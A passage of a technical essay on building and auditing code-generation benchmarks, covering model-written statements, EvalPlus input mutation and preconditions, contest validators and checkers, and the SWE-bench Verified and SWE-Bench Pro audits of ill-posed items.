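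The team also applied the method to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They took a Python solution to each problem, altered it and ran it to get the new answer. For most kinds of change, GPT-4o then described the alteration in English. As a check, GPT-4o translated the new problem back into Python, and the result had to match. The team then reviewed about 50 problems of each kind by hand and found that between 0% and 6.67% were invalid, depending on the kind of change. Even when the program had only put new numbers into the old sentences, 3.33% were invalid. The altered CRUXEval items contain no English, so they cannot become invalid in this way.

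The method also works only when running the code can produce the answer. In the Loop benchmark, the solver has to find a condition that stays true every time a loop repeats. Changing the program's values could mean that no such condition exists, so Xu and colleagues only added irrelevant variables and operations that didn't change the original values.

### Writing the statement last

If the solver can see the code `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, the only right answer to `second_largest([5, 5, 3]) == ??` is 3. If the builder shows only the sentence "return the second largest number in a list", 5 is also a defensible answer.

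When an item replaces code with a sentence, it is well-posed only if that sentence determines everything its tests enforce. Running the reference code shows what the code does, but not whether the sentence meets this requirement.

Several pipelines build items of this kind by starting with the code and writing the statement last. *CODEBENCHGEN* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2024) has a model adapt functions from GitHub until they run and pass tests. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a model write new solutions based on fragments of existing code. *CODE2BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses human-written functions unchanged.

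| | What a model writes | What execution determines | What is left | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Runnable version of the function, complete tests, statement | Whether the function passes the tests | 1,931 items from 4,079 fragments | Volunteers solved 81.3% of 64 items, with test results shown |
| Chou and colleagues | Solution, test inputs, statement | Every expected output | 3,920 items in 20 languages | Annotators judged 87.6% valid |
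| Zhang and colleagues | Input generators, runner, statement | Every expected output, and which branches the tests reach | 411 Python items from about 1.17 million functions, plus 249 Java items | None for finished items |

### Making the code and the tests agree

Much of the code on GitHub won't run by itself, because it depends on other files, online services or data. In CodeBenchGen, GPT-4 edits each fragment to make it run by itself. It writes stand-ins for missing modules, replaces online services with mock connections and puts the contents of files into strings, under instructions to remove as little of the original code as possible. It then writes tests with at least three assertions and supplies the expected values.

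Before any repair, 1,260 of the 4,079 functions passed their own tests. GPT-4 had up to three rounds to repair the rest, and in each round it could change the function, the surrounding code or the tests. This raised the number of passing functions to 2,343, 46% of which passed only after GPT-4's revisions.

CodeBenchGen has a model write the problem statement from the final code. If the statement had come first, changing the function to satisfy a wrong test would have put a bug into the reference. Writing the statement afterwards largely avoids this, because a mistaken edit becomes part of the task as long as the statement describes it. The edits also seem to have been modest, since the adapted functions shared on average 83% of their variable names with the originals. But one model wrote both the code and the first set of tests, so the two can share an error that running the tests won't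 expose.

Chou and colleagues get expected values by running code instead of asking a model for them. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, turns a fragment of educational code into a self-contained solution. It also writes two sets of test inputs: up to three simple ones to use as examples, and at least seven more for grading, including edge cases. A sandbox runs the solution on these inputs and records what it returns. The model combines the inputs and outputs into test functions. Once the solution passes them, the model writes the problem statement from the solution and the tests. Early statements often left out essential facts, such as the name of the function that the tests call, so the team gave the model a list of what every statement must contain. They followed this procedure for six languages and had a model translate problems into the other fourteen.

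Zhang and colleagues also record outputs, but on about 500 inputs per function. They generate these with property-based testing, in which a tester describes a kind of input, such as lists of integers, and a library produces hundreds of examples, including edge cases like the empty list. Testers normally check the results against a general rule, such as that reversing a list twice restores it. Code2Bench uses the same rule for every function: the solver's output must equal the reference's output. The functions come from code that developers published between May and September 2025, after the tested models' training data ended.

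Before any model attempts a Code2Bench item, the team does a dry run in which the runner grades the reference implementation as if a solver had submitted it. Every test has to pass. The expected values came from the same function, so the dry run is useful mainly for finding faults in the runner, which a model wrote.

Some items store their tests in JSON, which has no tuples and turns them into lists. If a reference returns the tuple `(1, 2)`, the stored answer comes back as `[1, 2]`, and a strict comparison would fail every solver that correctly returns the tuple. The dry run exposes this problem, along with missing imports and outputs that vary from run to run.

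A dry run cannot detect a runner that is too lenient, since a runner that passed every program would also pass the reference. In one published item that uses a library, the file stores only inputs and the runner calls the reference again during grading, so a dry run compares the reference with itself. A dry run also does not use the problem statement, so its result would be the same if the statement described a different function.

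### What the filters discard

Once code and tests agree, each pipeline discards more items, and this affects how sound the remaining ones are.

Xie and colleagues reran every item in one shared environment and removed those that failed or contained risky operations such as deleting files, leaving 1,931 of 2,343. They also had GPT-3.5, a weaker model, write additional tests, and kept a set only if the reference passed it. About 70% of the items gained tests, and GPT-4's score fell from 42.5% to 37.2%.

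The new tests may have caught wrong programs that the old ones missed, or they may have enforced details that the statement leaves open. Either would lower the score, and the reference passes all the new tests, so neither figure shows which happened. Xie and colleagues also found that GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 6.6 percentage points on tests that GPT-4 wrote, but by only 3.0 points on tests that GPT-3.5 wrote. They added the second model's tests partly to reduce this bias.

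To remove problems that are too easy, AutoCodeBench had a moderately capable model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, try each problem ten times and dropped those it solved every time, about a quarter of the Python problems. A model will rarely solve a problem ten times in a row if the tests enforce something that the statement omits, so the filter removes mostly sound problems and keeps most of the defective ones. If 10% of the problems were defective to begin with and the quarter removed were all sound, the defective share would rise to more than 13%.

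Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then compared each statement with its tests. It looked for faults such as mismatched names, random results and requirements missing from the statement, and the team removed the problems it flagged. In a sample that began with 3,600 problems, this step raised the average scores of five models by 4.9 to 7.5 points. Scores would rise if many of the discarded problems were defective, but removing hard but fair problems would also have raised them.

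Code2Bench starts with about 1.17 million Python functions and discards most of them because they depend on other parts of their projects. Later filters remove functions that are too simple, too complex or trivial, which leaves 794 candidates. The last and strictest filter requires the generated inputs to reach every branch of the function, so that each condition evaluates to both true and false at least once. Only 411 functions pass.

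A function can fail this filter because the input generator was too crude, or because the code guards against situations that never arise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they lose much error-handling code this way. For the functions that pass, the tests exercise every branch of the reference, but coverage tools do not measure whether the statement describes every branch.

### What people found in the finished items

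Xie and colleagues asked computer science graduate students to solve 64 of their items. The students could use search engines but not AI. They solved 81.3% of the items and rated 85% of the tests as reasonable and not trivial.

Students solved 81.3% of the items, but they saw the test results after each failed attempt and could try again, in some cases more than five times. They solved 34.4% at the first attempt, when they had only the statement and the surrounding code. Many of the early failures must have been ordinary mistakes, but some of the later successes came from students who learned an unstated requirement from an error message, so the 81.3% is not the share of items that are sound.

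This happened in one published case. The instructions for the function `monitors` specify a list with one tuple for monitoring a classifier's accuracy. The test also requires the tuple to begin with the text "acc", which isn't in the instructions. A student's second attempt left it out. The error message displayed the failing line of the test, which included "acc", and the third attempt passed.

The same item also has the opposite fault, because a program that measures nothing and returns `[("acc", 0)]` would pass its test. The method that should measure accuracy is an empty stub in the surrounding code, and the test checks only the list, its length and the label.

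Six professional annotators reviewed AutoCodeBench items in six languages and decided whether the tests were correct and matched the problem statement. They accepted 87.6% overall, ranging from 83.5% for Python to 93.3% for Shell. Chou and colleagues gave them a critique of each item by DeepSeek-R1, the model that had already filtered the items with the same checklist. The model would probably miss the same defects a second time, and annotators who relied on its critiques could miss them too, so the true share of correct items may be lower. The review did not cover the fourteen languages that depended on translation.

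Incomplete statements were the most common fault, ahead of logical errors in the statements and errors in the tests. Some tests used a class or function name that the statement left out, and others required a particular sentence as output for an edge case. The team noticed similar problems in BigCodeBench, a benchmark that people annotated by hand, so such gaps are not limited to model-written statements.

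If about one item in eight is defective, even a perfect programmer can expect to score only about 88%, apart from lucky guesses. This limit mattered less in 2025, when Claude Opus 4, the best model on the benchmark, scored 44.6% in these six languages. As models get closer to the limit, defective items account for a larger share of their failures.

Zhang and colleagues report no human judgement of their finished items. Two experts labelled 50 functions to check one of the earlier filters and agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o, but they judged only whether each function was substantial enough to use.

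The published examples suggest that a review of the statements would be worthwhile. In one item, which merges nested data, the statement has a rule for every branch of the code and seems entirely sound. Another measures repetition in a text by looking at n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. GPT-4o's statement asks for the proportion of n-grams that appear more than once. The reference essentially computes this:

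```python
counts = Counter(ngrams)
repeated = sum(1 for c in counts.values() if c > 1)
return repeated / len(ngrams)
```

The text "a a a a a a" contains four n-grams of length 3, all identical. Each appears more than once, so the natural answer is 1. The reference returns 0.25 because it counts the repeated n-gram once and divides by four. This input is one of the fixed examples in the item's test generator, so a solver who follows the statement literally fails the item.

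The same statement specifies an error when n is zero or negative, but the reference never raises one. This mistake is harmless because the tests only use n from 1 to 5. Neither problem shows up in a dry run.

Cases like this cast some doubt on a result that Zhang and colleagues emphasise. On Python items that need no libraries, an average of 6.94% of submissions passed at least 98% of the tests but not all of them, compared with 4.57% on items that use libraries. The team concludes that a smaller test suite would have accepted these faulty programs, which must be true of many of them.

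But their main illustration is a numerical function on which nearly all ten models failed in the same way. DeepSeek-V3's version passed 494 of 500 tests and failed the other six by tiny rounding differences, because it did the arithmetic in a different order from the reference. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that models lack engineering skill. But unless the statement specified that order or that precision, the runner wrongly rejected a correct program. Using 500 recorded outputs per item makes such rejections more likely.

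## Adding test inputs to existing items, and keeping the inputs valid

Handwritten benchmarks contain few tests, so wrong programs can pass. But each item comes with a reference implementation, and a builder can add a test by running the reference on a new input and recording its output as the expected value. The larger test suite can therefore be no more correct than the reference, and inputs that the problem was not meant to allow can make it worse than the original suite.

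### Running two programs on the same input

The underlying method is differential testing, which runs two or more comparable programs on the same input and looks for differences. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL used it to test compilers. They generated random C programs and gave each one to several compilers. If one compiler's version of a program behaved differently from the others, crashed or ran forever, the engineers had a possible bug to examine. Nobody had to work out the right output beforehand, so the method uses computer time in place of human effort.

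Two correct compilers can also produce different results, because the C standard leaves some behaviour undefined, such as shifting a number by more bits than it contains, and allows compilers to handle it in any way. McKeeman's team used assertions to remove these cases. When two compilers gave different results, a tool rebuilt the test program with a check around every arithmetic operation and ran it again. If a check failed, the team threw the test away.

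McKeeman's engineers investigated a disagreement between compilers before blaming either one. A benchmark also compares two programs, the reference and a candidate, but it counts every disagreement as the candidate's error, so the reference must be correct and the input valid before grading starts.

### How EvalPlus enlarged HumanEval

The best-known use of this method on a benchmark is EvalPlus, a tool that Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, applied to the 164 problems of HumanEval. One problem asks for the sorted common elements of two lists, without repeats. ChatGPT's answer, slightly condensed, was:

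```python
def common(l1, l2):
    common_elements = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(common_elements))
```

The first line sorts the numbers, but the second can lose that order because it puts them in a set, which has no fixed order. On HumanEval's own inputs the numbers happened to come out sorted, so the program passed. When both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`, it returns `[8, 1, 6]`.

To find such inputs, Liu and colleagues first showed ChatGPT the reference and a few existing tests and asked for difficult, complex or unusual inputs. Three versions of this prompt produced about 30 seed inputs per problem. A model is good at this step because it can respect conditions that a random generator would struggle with, such as that a string must be a palindrome. It is also slow and expensive, so a simple program did the rest:

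```python
pool = old_inputs + seed_inputs
while time_remains():
    x = mutate(random.choice(pool))
    if is_valid(x):
        pool.append(x)
```

The function `mutate` makes a small change suited to the type of the data, which Liu and colleagues call type-aware mutation. It adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1 from it, removes or repeats part of a string, and removes, repeats, inserts or alters an item in a list. This kind of mutation alters inputs and is unrelated to mutants, which are altered programs. The program also reuses fragments from earlier inputs, which helps when a problem requires particular words or symbols. The target was 1,000 new inputs per problem within an hour.

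The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, up from 9.6. Four problems inflated the old average by comparing the candidate with a reference on about 100 random inputs. Without those random checks, the old average was 7.3.

A candidate must match the reference's output exactly, except that decimal numbers may differ within a small tolerance. It must also finish each test within four times the reference's running time, or within 0.2 seconds if that is longer.

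Most of the new tests were redundant. Liu and colleagues built a smaller version with just enough tests to reach the same branches of the reference solution and catch the same mutants and the same wrong programs written by language models. To evaluate a model on this version, they chose the tests without using that model's own wrong programs. The smaller version averages 16.1 tests per problem, yet GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to its 76.2% on the full set. Tests chosen only to reach the same branches were much worse at exposing errors, and GPT-4 would have scored 86.0% on them.

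### What happened to the scores

Scores fell for nearly all of the 26 models in the 2023 study. These are the percentages of problems that four of them solved when each gave its single most likely answer:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |

GPT-4 solved 20 fewer of the 164 problems under the new tests. Liu and colleagues put more weight on the change in ranking among the other three models. Both open models beat ChatGPT on the new tests, though neither had on the old ones.

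That reversal is much less well established than the fall in scores. WizardCoder leads ChatGPT by only two problems on HumanEval+. The team also averaged results over many random answers from each model, and by that measure Phind-CodeLlama was ahead of ChatGPT and WizardCoder was behind it on both sets of tests.

The findings above are now out of date. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) gave recent leading models 24 problems spread evenly across HumanEval and checked their programs with the HumanEval+ tests. Only 22 of 360 programs were wrong, with error rates for individual models ranging from 3% to 12%. The errors were ordinary logic mistakes, such as a loop that stops one number too early.

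### Inputs outside the problem's domain

Type-aware mutation knows that an input is a list of numbers, but not what the problem requires of the list. In the running example, `second_largest`, it might start from `[3, 9, 5]`, remove one item and then another, and arrive at a list with a single number. The list `[7]` from the second section, which has no second largest number, is an input of this kind. Here are three programs that agree on every list with at least two different numbers:

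| Program | Result for `[7]` |
|---|---|
| `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` | Raises an error |
| `sorted(set(xs))[-2:][0]` | Returns 7 |
| `([None] + sorted(set(xs)))[-2]` | Returns `None` |

Any of them could serve as the reference. If the builder chose the second, the recorded answer for `[7]` would be 7, and the other two programs would fail although nothing is wrong with them.

A precondition prevents this. Liu and colleagues wrote preconditions by hand for 83 of the 164 problems, as assertions at the start of the reference. For the running example:

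```python
def second_largest(xs):
    assert len(set(xs)) >= 2
    return sorted(set(xs))[-2]
```

Preconditions use the same Python keyword as the tests, `assert`. A failed test assertion means the candidate program failed the test, while a failed precondition means the input is invalid, so the builder discards it before running any candidate. Liu and colleagues suggest that builders could also show preconditions to the solver to supplement a vague problem statement.

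Preconditions are easy to get slightly wrong. One that is too loose leads to rejecting correct programs. The obvious choice here, `len(xs) >= 2`, excludes `[7]` but admits `[5, 5]`, on which the three programs disagree in the same way. The version above excludes both but still admits `[5, 5, 3]`, for which the statement allows two answers. A builder could remove the dispute without changing the statement by requiring all the numbers to be different. That precondition would be too tight and lead to accepting incorrect programs, because no test would contain a duplicate and even a program that crashes on duplicates would pass.

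### The errors in HumanEval's own references

With more inputs, a benchmark also depends more on its reference solutions. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote all of HumanEval's references before recording any answers, and found defects in 18 of the originals (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of a reasonable size.

One of the ten is the reference for problem 124, which checks whether a date is valid. Its rule for the months with 30 days, here with a name in place of the list of months, is:

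```python
if month in THIRTY_DAY_MONTHS and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

The author evidently meant the whole condition to apply only to those months. But Python evaluates `and` before `or`, as arithmetic does multiplication before addition, so it reads the line as

```python
if (month in THIRTY_DAY_MONTHS and day < 1) or day > 30:
```

For the input 12-31-1999, the part in brackets is false because December is not one of those months. But 31 is greater than 30, so the whole condition is true and the function declares New Year's Eve invalid. It does the same to the 31st of every other month that has one. The cure is to put the brackets around the two tests of the day:

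```python
if month in THIRTY_DAY_MONTHS and (day < 1 or day > 30):
```

The team found the defects by running the old and rewritten references on the same inputs and comparing the results. None of HumanEval's original tests exposed the date error, and new inputs alone would not have exposed it either, because the builder would have recorded the old reference's incorrect False for 12-31-1999 as the expected output.

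Until then the faulty reference had caused little harm because no test triggered the error. If the team had recorded 1,000 of its outputs as expected results, every correct date checker would probably have failed.

The comparison cannot reveal errors that both references share. A stronger method is to prove that a program satisfies a formal specification. Volunteers are doing this for HumanEval in the proof language Lean. Reservoir's *Verified hand-written Lean solutions to HumanEval* describes their collection, which does not yet cover every problem. Someone still has to check that each formal specification matches the English statement.

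### Repairs after release

HumanEval+ needed repairs of its own. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus* reproduces the project's release notes, which give the numbers of the affected problems:

| Release | Preconditions repaired | Other repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.6 | 0, 3, 9, 53, 75, 129, 148 | Reference of 140 |
| 0.1.7 | 6, 116, 126 | Extreme inputs removed from 32 |
| 0.2.0 | 1, 2, 28, 32, 35, 99, 160 | Tests of 0, 3, 9 and 148; statement of 114 |
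| 0.2.1 | None | Oracle of 32 |

A later release improved more preconditions and oracles without giving the numbers of the problems.

Only one of the rewritten references appears in the table, and its repair is listed as minor in the notes. Most of the other entries involve preconditions, across 17 problems. Rewriting the references seems to have worked well, but deciding which inputs are fair was harder. Problem 32 needed attention in three releases. The task is to find a zero of a polynomial, which can have several, so a correct program may not match the reference.

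The test runner also rejected some correct programs. Early versions gave a program only twice the reference solution's running time, with a minimum of 0.05 seconds, and the project relaxed both limits because programs could not meet them on slower computers. The supplied test environment ran an older version of Python, which rejected programs written in newer syntax. Some of the early drop in HumanEval+ scores may have come from faults like these, but the notes contain no estimate of how much.

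MBPP's makers had verified about 427 of its problems by hand. The EvalPlus team checked these again, kept 399, corrected faulty reference solutions and raised the average number of tests from 3.1 to 108.5. In April 2024 it removed another 21 problems as broken and told users to expect scores to rise by about 4 percentage points. A model that had scored 72% on the 399 problems and failed all 21 would score 76% on the rest. The estimate is therefore consistent with models having failed nearly all the broken problems, which had passed two rounds of human checking. Two months later the project improved three more reference solutions.

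### Contest problems: validators, generators and checkers

Contest problems impose stricter conditions on their inputs. In a typical problem, some tasks must come before others, and the program must find an order in which to do them all. The input must not contain a cycle, such as A before B, B before C and C before A, because then no such order exists. Mutation often breaks rules like this, and it can even break the format, for example by changing the number that specifies how many lines follow.

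CodeContests includes mutated tests that were added to catch more wrong programs. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined all 1.18 million of these tests and found that only 67.1% had valid inputs. In more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they studied, the tests rejected at least nine in ten wrong programs but also at least nine in ten correct ones. The two main reasons were that some inputs were invalid and that CodeContests accepted only one answer to problems that have several.

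Their replacement has a language model write three programs for each problem, using a library that contest organisers wrote for the purpose.

From the problem statement, the model lists the constraints and the mistakes that contestants might make, then writes a generator, which is a program that produces inputs according to adjustable settings. In one published example, the solver has to connect several buildings in a garden by paving over as few flowers as possible. The generator can place the buildings in the corners, in a line or in a block, and can give every square the minimum or maximum number of flowers. The model also supplies about 20 commands that run the generator with different settings. A generator can produce inputs that are too large for a model to write out itself, such as a network with a million points.

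A validator is the programming-contest equivalent of a precondition. It reads an input and accepts it or reports which constraint it violates. The model that wrote the generator receives this report and revises its work until every input passes. Running a correct solution on the inputs then produces the expected outputs.

A checker decides whether a candidate's output is acceptable. About a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, have more than one right answer. The model writes a checker for these that tests the answer itself. For the rest, it chooses a ready-made checker, such as one that compares decimal numbers within a tolerance. In the garden problem, the checker adds up the flowers under the paving, compares the total with the reference's minimum, and verifies that the paving connects all the buildings.

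A checker like this can also catch a bad reference, since a valid plan with a lower total means the reference did not find the minimum. The published checker tests for this too early, comparing the totals before it checks the connections. A program that paves nothing and reports a total of zero would therefore trigger the error meant for a faulty reference instead of getting "wrong answer".

### How accurate the new contest tests are

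Wang and colleagues tested CodeContests+ on 1.72 million contestant submissions, up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect per problem. They counted the problems whose tests accepted at least 90% of the correct programs and rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones. CodeContests+ had nearly twice as many such problems as CodeContests when it used about 98 tests per problem, and over 80% more when it used about 25, a quarter as many as CodeContests.

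Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, measured the same datasets from outside, on 7,538 problems with 13 correct and 13 incorrect submissions each. They also measured a rival method of their own:

| Test set | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% |

By this measure, CodeContests+ still rejects nearly a third of correct programs. Cai and colleagues measured 14% to 16% for the same dataset, using different pools of submissions. The difference is too large to be chance and may come from the choice of problems or from how each team used the checkers. Either way, valid inputs and checkers improved CodeContests mainly by making it reject fewer correct programs. The old tests were marginally better at rejecting incorrect programs, perhaps because an invalid input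 can make almost any program fail.

The labels on the submissions also contain errors. For one Codeforces problem, Wang and colleagues show a program that passed the official tests but returns 2 on an input from their generator, when the right answer is 3. In the statistics, this program counts as a correct one that the new tests wrongly reject.

### When a model writes the validator

CodeContests+ reports that 100% of its inputs are valid, but this means only that they passed model-written validators. The 67.1% figure for the old dataset comes from the same validators. People make mistakes in this work too, and the 2007 world finals of the main university programming contest included a problem with an invalid test. It is hard to tell when a model-written validator is wrong.

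Wang and colleagues ran each validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement. Those samples are all valid, so they can show that a validator is too strict but not that it is too loose. If the model overlooks a constraint, the validator accepts every input that violates it, and the team concedes that it can't detect this automatically.

A model can notice a constraint and still write an incomplete check for it. For example, one problem about colouring a map states that no two countries share any area. A published validator for this problem looks for a corner of one country strictly inside another, and for borders that cross. It would accept an invalid map in which two countries occupy exactly the same square, because their corners and borders coincide. Testing the validator on valid samples could not expose this error.

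Testing a validator properly requires invalid inputs as well as valid ones. Zhou and colleagues have a model write 40 inputs for each problem, 10 valid and 30 narrowly invalid. The model also writes three validators, and the one that classifies the most inputs correctly is kept. This should remove many coding errors. It helps less when the model misreads the problem statement, because the same model writes the validators, the inputs and the labels. If it misses a constraint throughout, all three validators can score 40 out of 40. *Solvita* (2026), a system for solving contest problems, has a similar weakness, since its prompts for the generator and the validator contain the same problem description and list of constraints.

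Results on real problems are nonetheless encouraging. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, the tests of Zhou and colleagues wrongly accepted 1.3% of incorrect programs and wrongly rejected 1.2% of correct ones. The low rate of wrong rejections suggests that their validators did not often miss constraints that matter. However, language models wrote the programs in this trial, and on the larger set of human submissions, the tests wrongly rejected 14.1% of correct programs. The two trials also used different models to write the tests.

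In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) have the model try to break the validator and checker it wrote. The model tries to construct an invalid input that the validator accepts and a valid one that the validator rejects, and it revises the validator whenever an attempt succeeds. It tests the checker in the same way, using wrong answers that look right and right answers that look unusual. A wrong answer mislabelled as right would make the checker worse, so the team allows only small inputs here, requires written reasoning and has a second model review that reasoning.

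People had to write or repair the validator or checker in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for hard problems. Some constraints are difficult to check. If a problem statement guarantees that a network contains a route visiting every point exactly once, the validator has to confirm that the route exists, which can be harder than solving the problem itself.

For the published benchmark, people reviewed every validator and checker that these attacks had changed. This review would not have covered a validator that missed a constraint and went unchanged because the attacking model overlooked the same constraint. In a separate check that did not depend on the attacks, experienced contestants inspected 600 randomly chosen generated tests and found every input valid. If they missed nothing, this suggests that fewer than about one in 200 of the generated tests have invalid inputs.

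Old contest problems also come with thousands of accepted programs. If those programs disagree on an input, the input may break a rule that the validator missed. This check can't be used on a newly written problem, because it has no accepted programs.

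## Ill-posed items that pass the filter

An item can have valid inputs, a correct reference and repeatable tests and still be unfair to the solver. The duplicates test from the running example, `second_largest([5, 5, 3]) == 3`, accepts the reference, `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, but rejects `sorted(xs)[-2]`, although the statement allows both.

Running the reference more often, or on more inputs, cannot expose this, because the computer never runs the statement. Let $S$ be the set of programs that satisfy some reasonable reading of the statement, $T$ the set of programs that pass every test, and $r$ the reference. Then

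$$\text{the filter checks } r \in T, \qquad \text{a well-posed item requires } S \subseteq T$$

Both programs above belong to $S$, but only the reference belongs to $T$. The reference is also an unusually poor sample of $S$, because whoever wrote the tests had usually seen or written it, so the tests tend to match its choices. Unlike the faulty references in HumanEval, this reference is correct, and so are many of the programs that its tests reject.

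### Tests that must fail before the fix and pass after it

Benchmarks built from software repositories have this problem on a larger scale. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes each item from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that developers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The solver receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and never sees the tests. The reference is the gold patch, and the tests come from the same pull request, the bundle of changes in which a developer submitted the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two groups of tests, which differ in how they behave on the old code:

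| Before the human fix | After the human fix | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | To check that the solver resolved the issue |
| Passes | Passes | To check that the solver broke nothing else |

A solver's change must pass both groups of tests. The first row is stricter than the ordinary filter because a test that checks nothing would also pass on the old code, so it could not count as evidence of a fix.

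The filter keeps tests that fail before the developer's change and pass after it, but that change may include things that aren't in the issue. Suppose a project's `second_largest` used `sorted(xs)[-2]`, a user reported that it crashes on an empty list, and the developer who fixed the crash also switched to a set. A new test that expects 3 from the list 5, 5, 3 would fail before the fix and pass after it, so solvers who had read only about the crash would be graded on how they handle duplicates. A test that calls a new function by name automatically fails before the change, since the old code contains no such function.

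### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove such items by hand. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers on each, and the 500 problems they kept became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* gives an example from the original set in which an issue reports that a function in the library scikit-learn ignores its `copy` argument. A developer could fix this by making the argument work or by removing it, and tests written for one fix could fail the other.

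On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published a second review, this time of 138 problems from the cleaned set. These were the problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of one implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
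| Tests check functions that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The audit's 59.4% comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only the problems that a strong model found hardest, which are bound to include any impossible ones. Tests that reject correct programs are probably much rarer in the other 362 problems, which o3 solved reliably. But tests that are too lenient make a problem easier to pass, so an audit of problems the model failed would tend to miss them.

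If no solver could pass the 82 items, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models' scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, so they were close to that limit.

Somewhat surprisingly, many faults survived the first review. The second review used twice as many engineers per problem, but it could also use a strong model's repeated failures to find where a statement and its test might disagree. Without that guidance, a reviewer may not notice the disagreement because both look plausible.

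### Two items that reject correct fixes

One of the 138 problems comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user reports in the issue that pyreverse ignores type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. For example, the user would like the parameter `a: str = None` to appear in the diagram as `a : String`.

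The developer who fixed this put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`. The test file imports it in one of its opening lines:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions the name of the new function that the tests import. A solver could add the same logic to an existing function, or give the new one another name, and still produce a perfect diagram. Python would then stop with an error at the import line, so none of the tests in the file would run and the solver would fail without its diagram being checked.

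The item satisfies the before-and-after rule because the import fails on the old code, where `get_annotation` does not exist, and succeeds on the fixed code. A builder could repair the item by adding the name to the problem statement, or by testing what pyreverse draws instead of how the developer organised the code.

The other published case involves sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` solves

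$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

which means finding every $x$ whose $n$-th power leaves the same remainder as $a$ on division by $p$. The issue concerns the call `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. Since $17 \times 17$ is a multiple of 17, its remainder is 0, and $x = 0$ is a solution because $0^5 = 0$. The function leaves it out. A solver need only check whether $a$ is a multiple of $p$ and, if so, include 0 in the answer.

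The original pull request fixed three issues. According to its notes, the function also gained support for composite moduli, meaning values of $p$ that are not prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the statement in SWE-bench Verified contains the text of only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed tests for the other two. To pass, a solver would have to build features that the issue does not request, whereas in the pylint case it can deliver everything the user wanted and still fail because of a name.

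Models sometimes passed such items, and it is troubling that they seem to have done so by recalling details missing from the problem statement. One problem from the web framework Django requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the statement does not explicitly call for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django introduced this parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

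OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce material from some of the original fixes. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the statement and the fix, including the line numbers. A model can therefore pass an ill-posed item because it was trained on the gold patch, while an equally skilled model that wasn't fails. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

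### SWE-Bench Pro and the withdrawn recommendation

SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 repositories. Scale Labs, which publishes it, says that experts add context and requirements to underspecified issues instead of discarding them. In principle this solves the pylint problem, because an expert can write down the name that the tests import.

The day after OpenAI's announcement, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. The added requirements often went far beyond what the tests needed and described parts of the gold patch that no test checks. Some tests were too lenient. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, yet both tests supply an email address. The post speculates that the builders took any code change that touched a test file, even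 if the developers had only updated old tests to suit a new function signature.

The worst case in the post comes from flipt, whose developers added an "is not one of" operator that mistakenly behaved like "is one of". They later fixed it, but the benchmark uses the earlier version. One test checks the value 3 against the list 5, 3.14159, 4. The operator should return true because 3 is not in the list, but the test requires false, so a correct solution fails. The filter keeps the test because the reference solution has the same bug.

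Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, measured the graders directly in May 2026. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt every task three times, and asked a language model to judge whether each attempt really solved the problem:

| Benchmark | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
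|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

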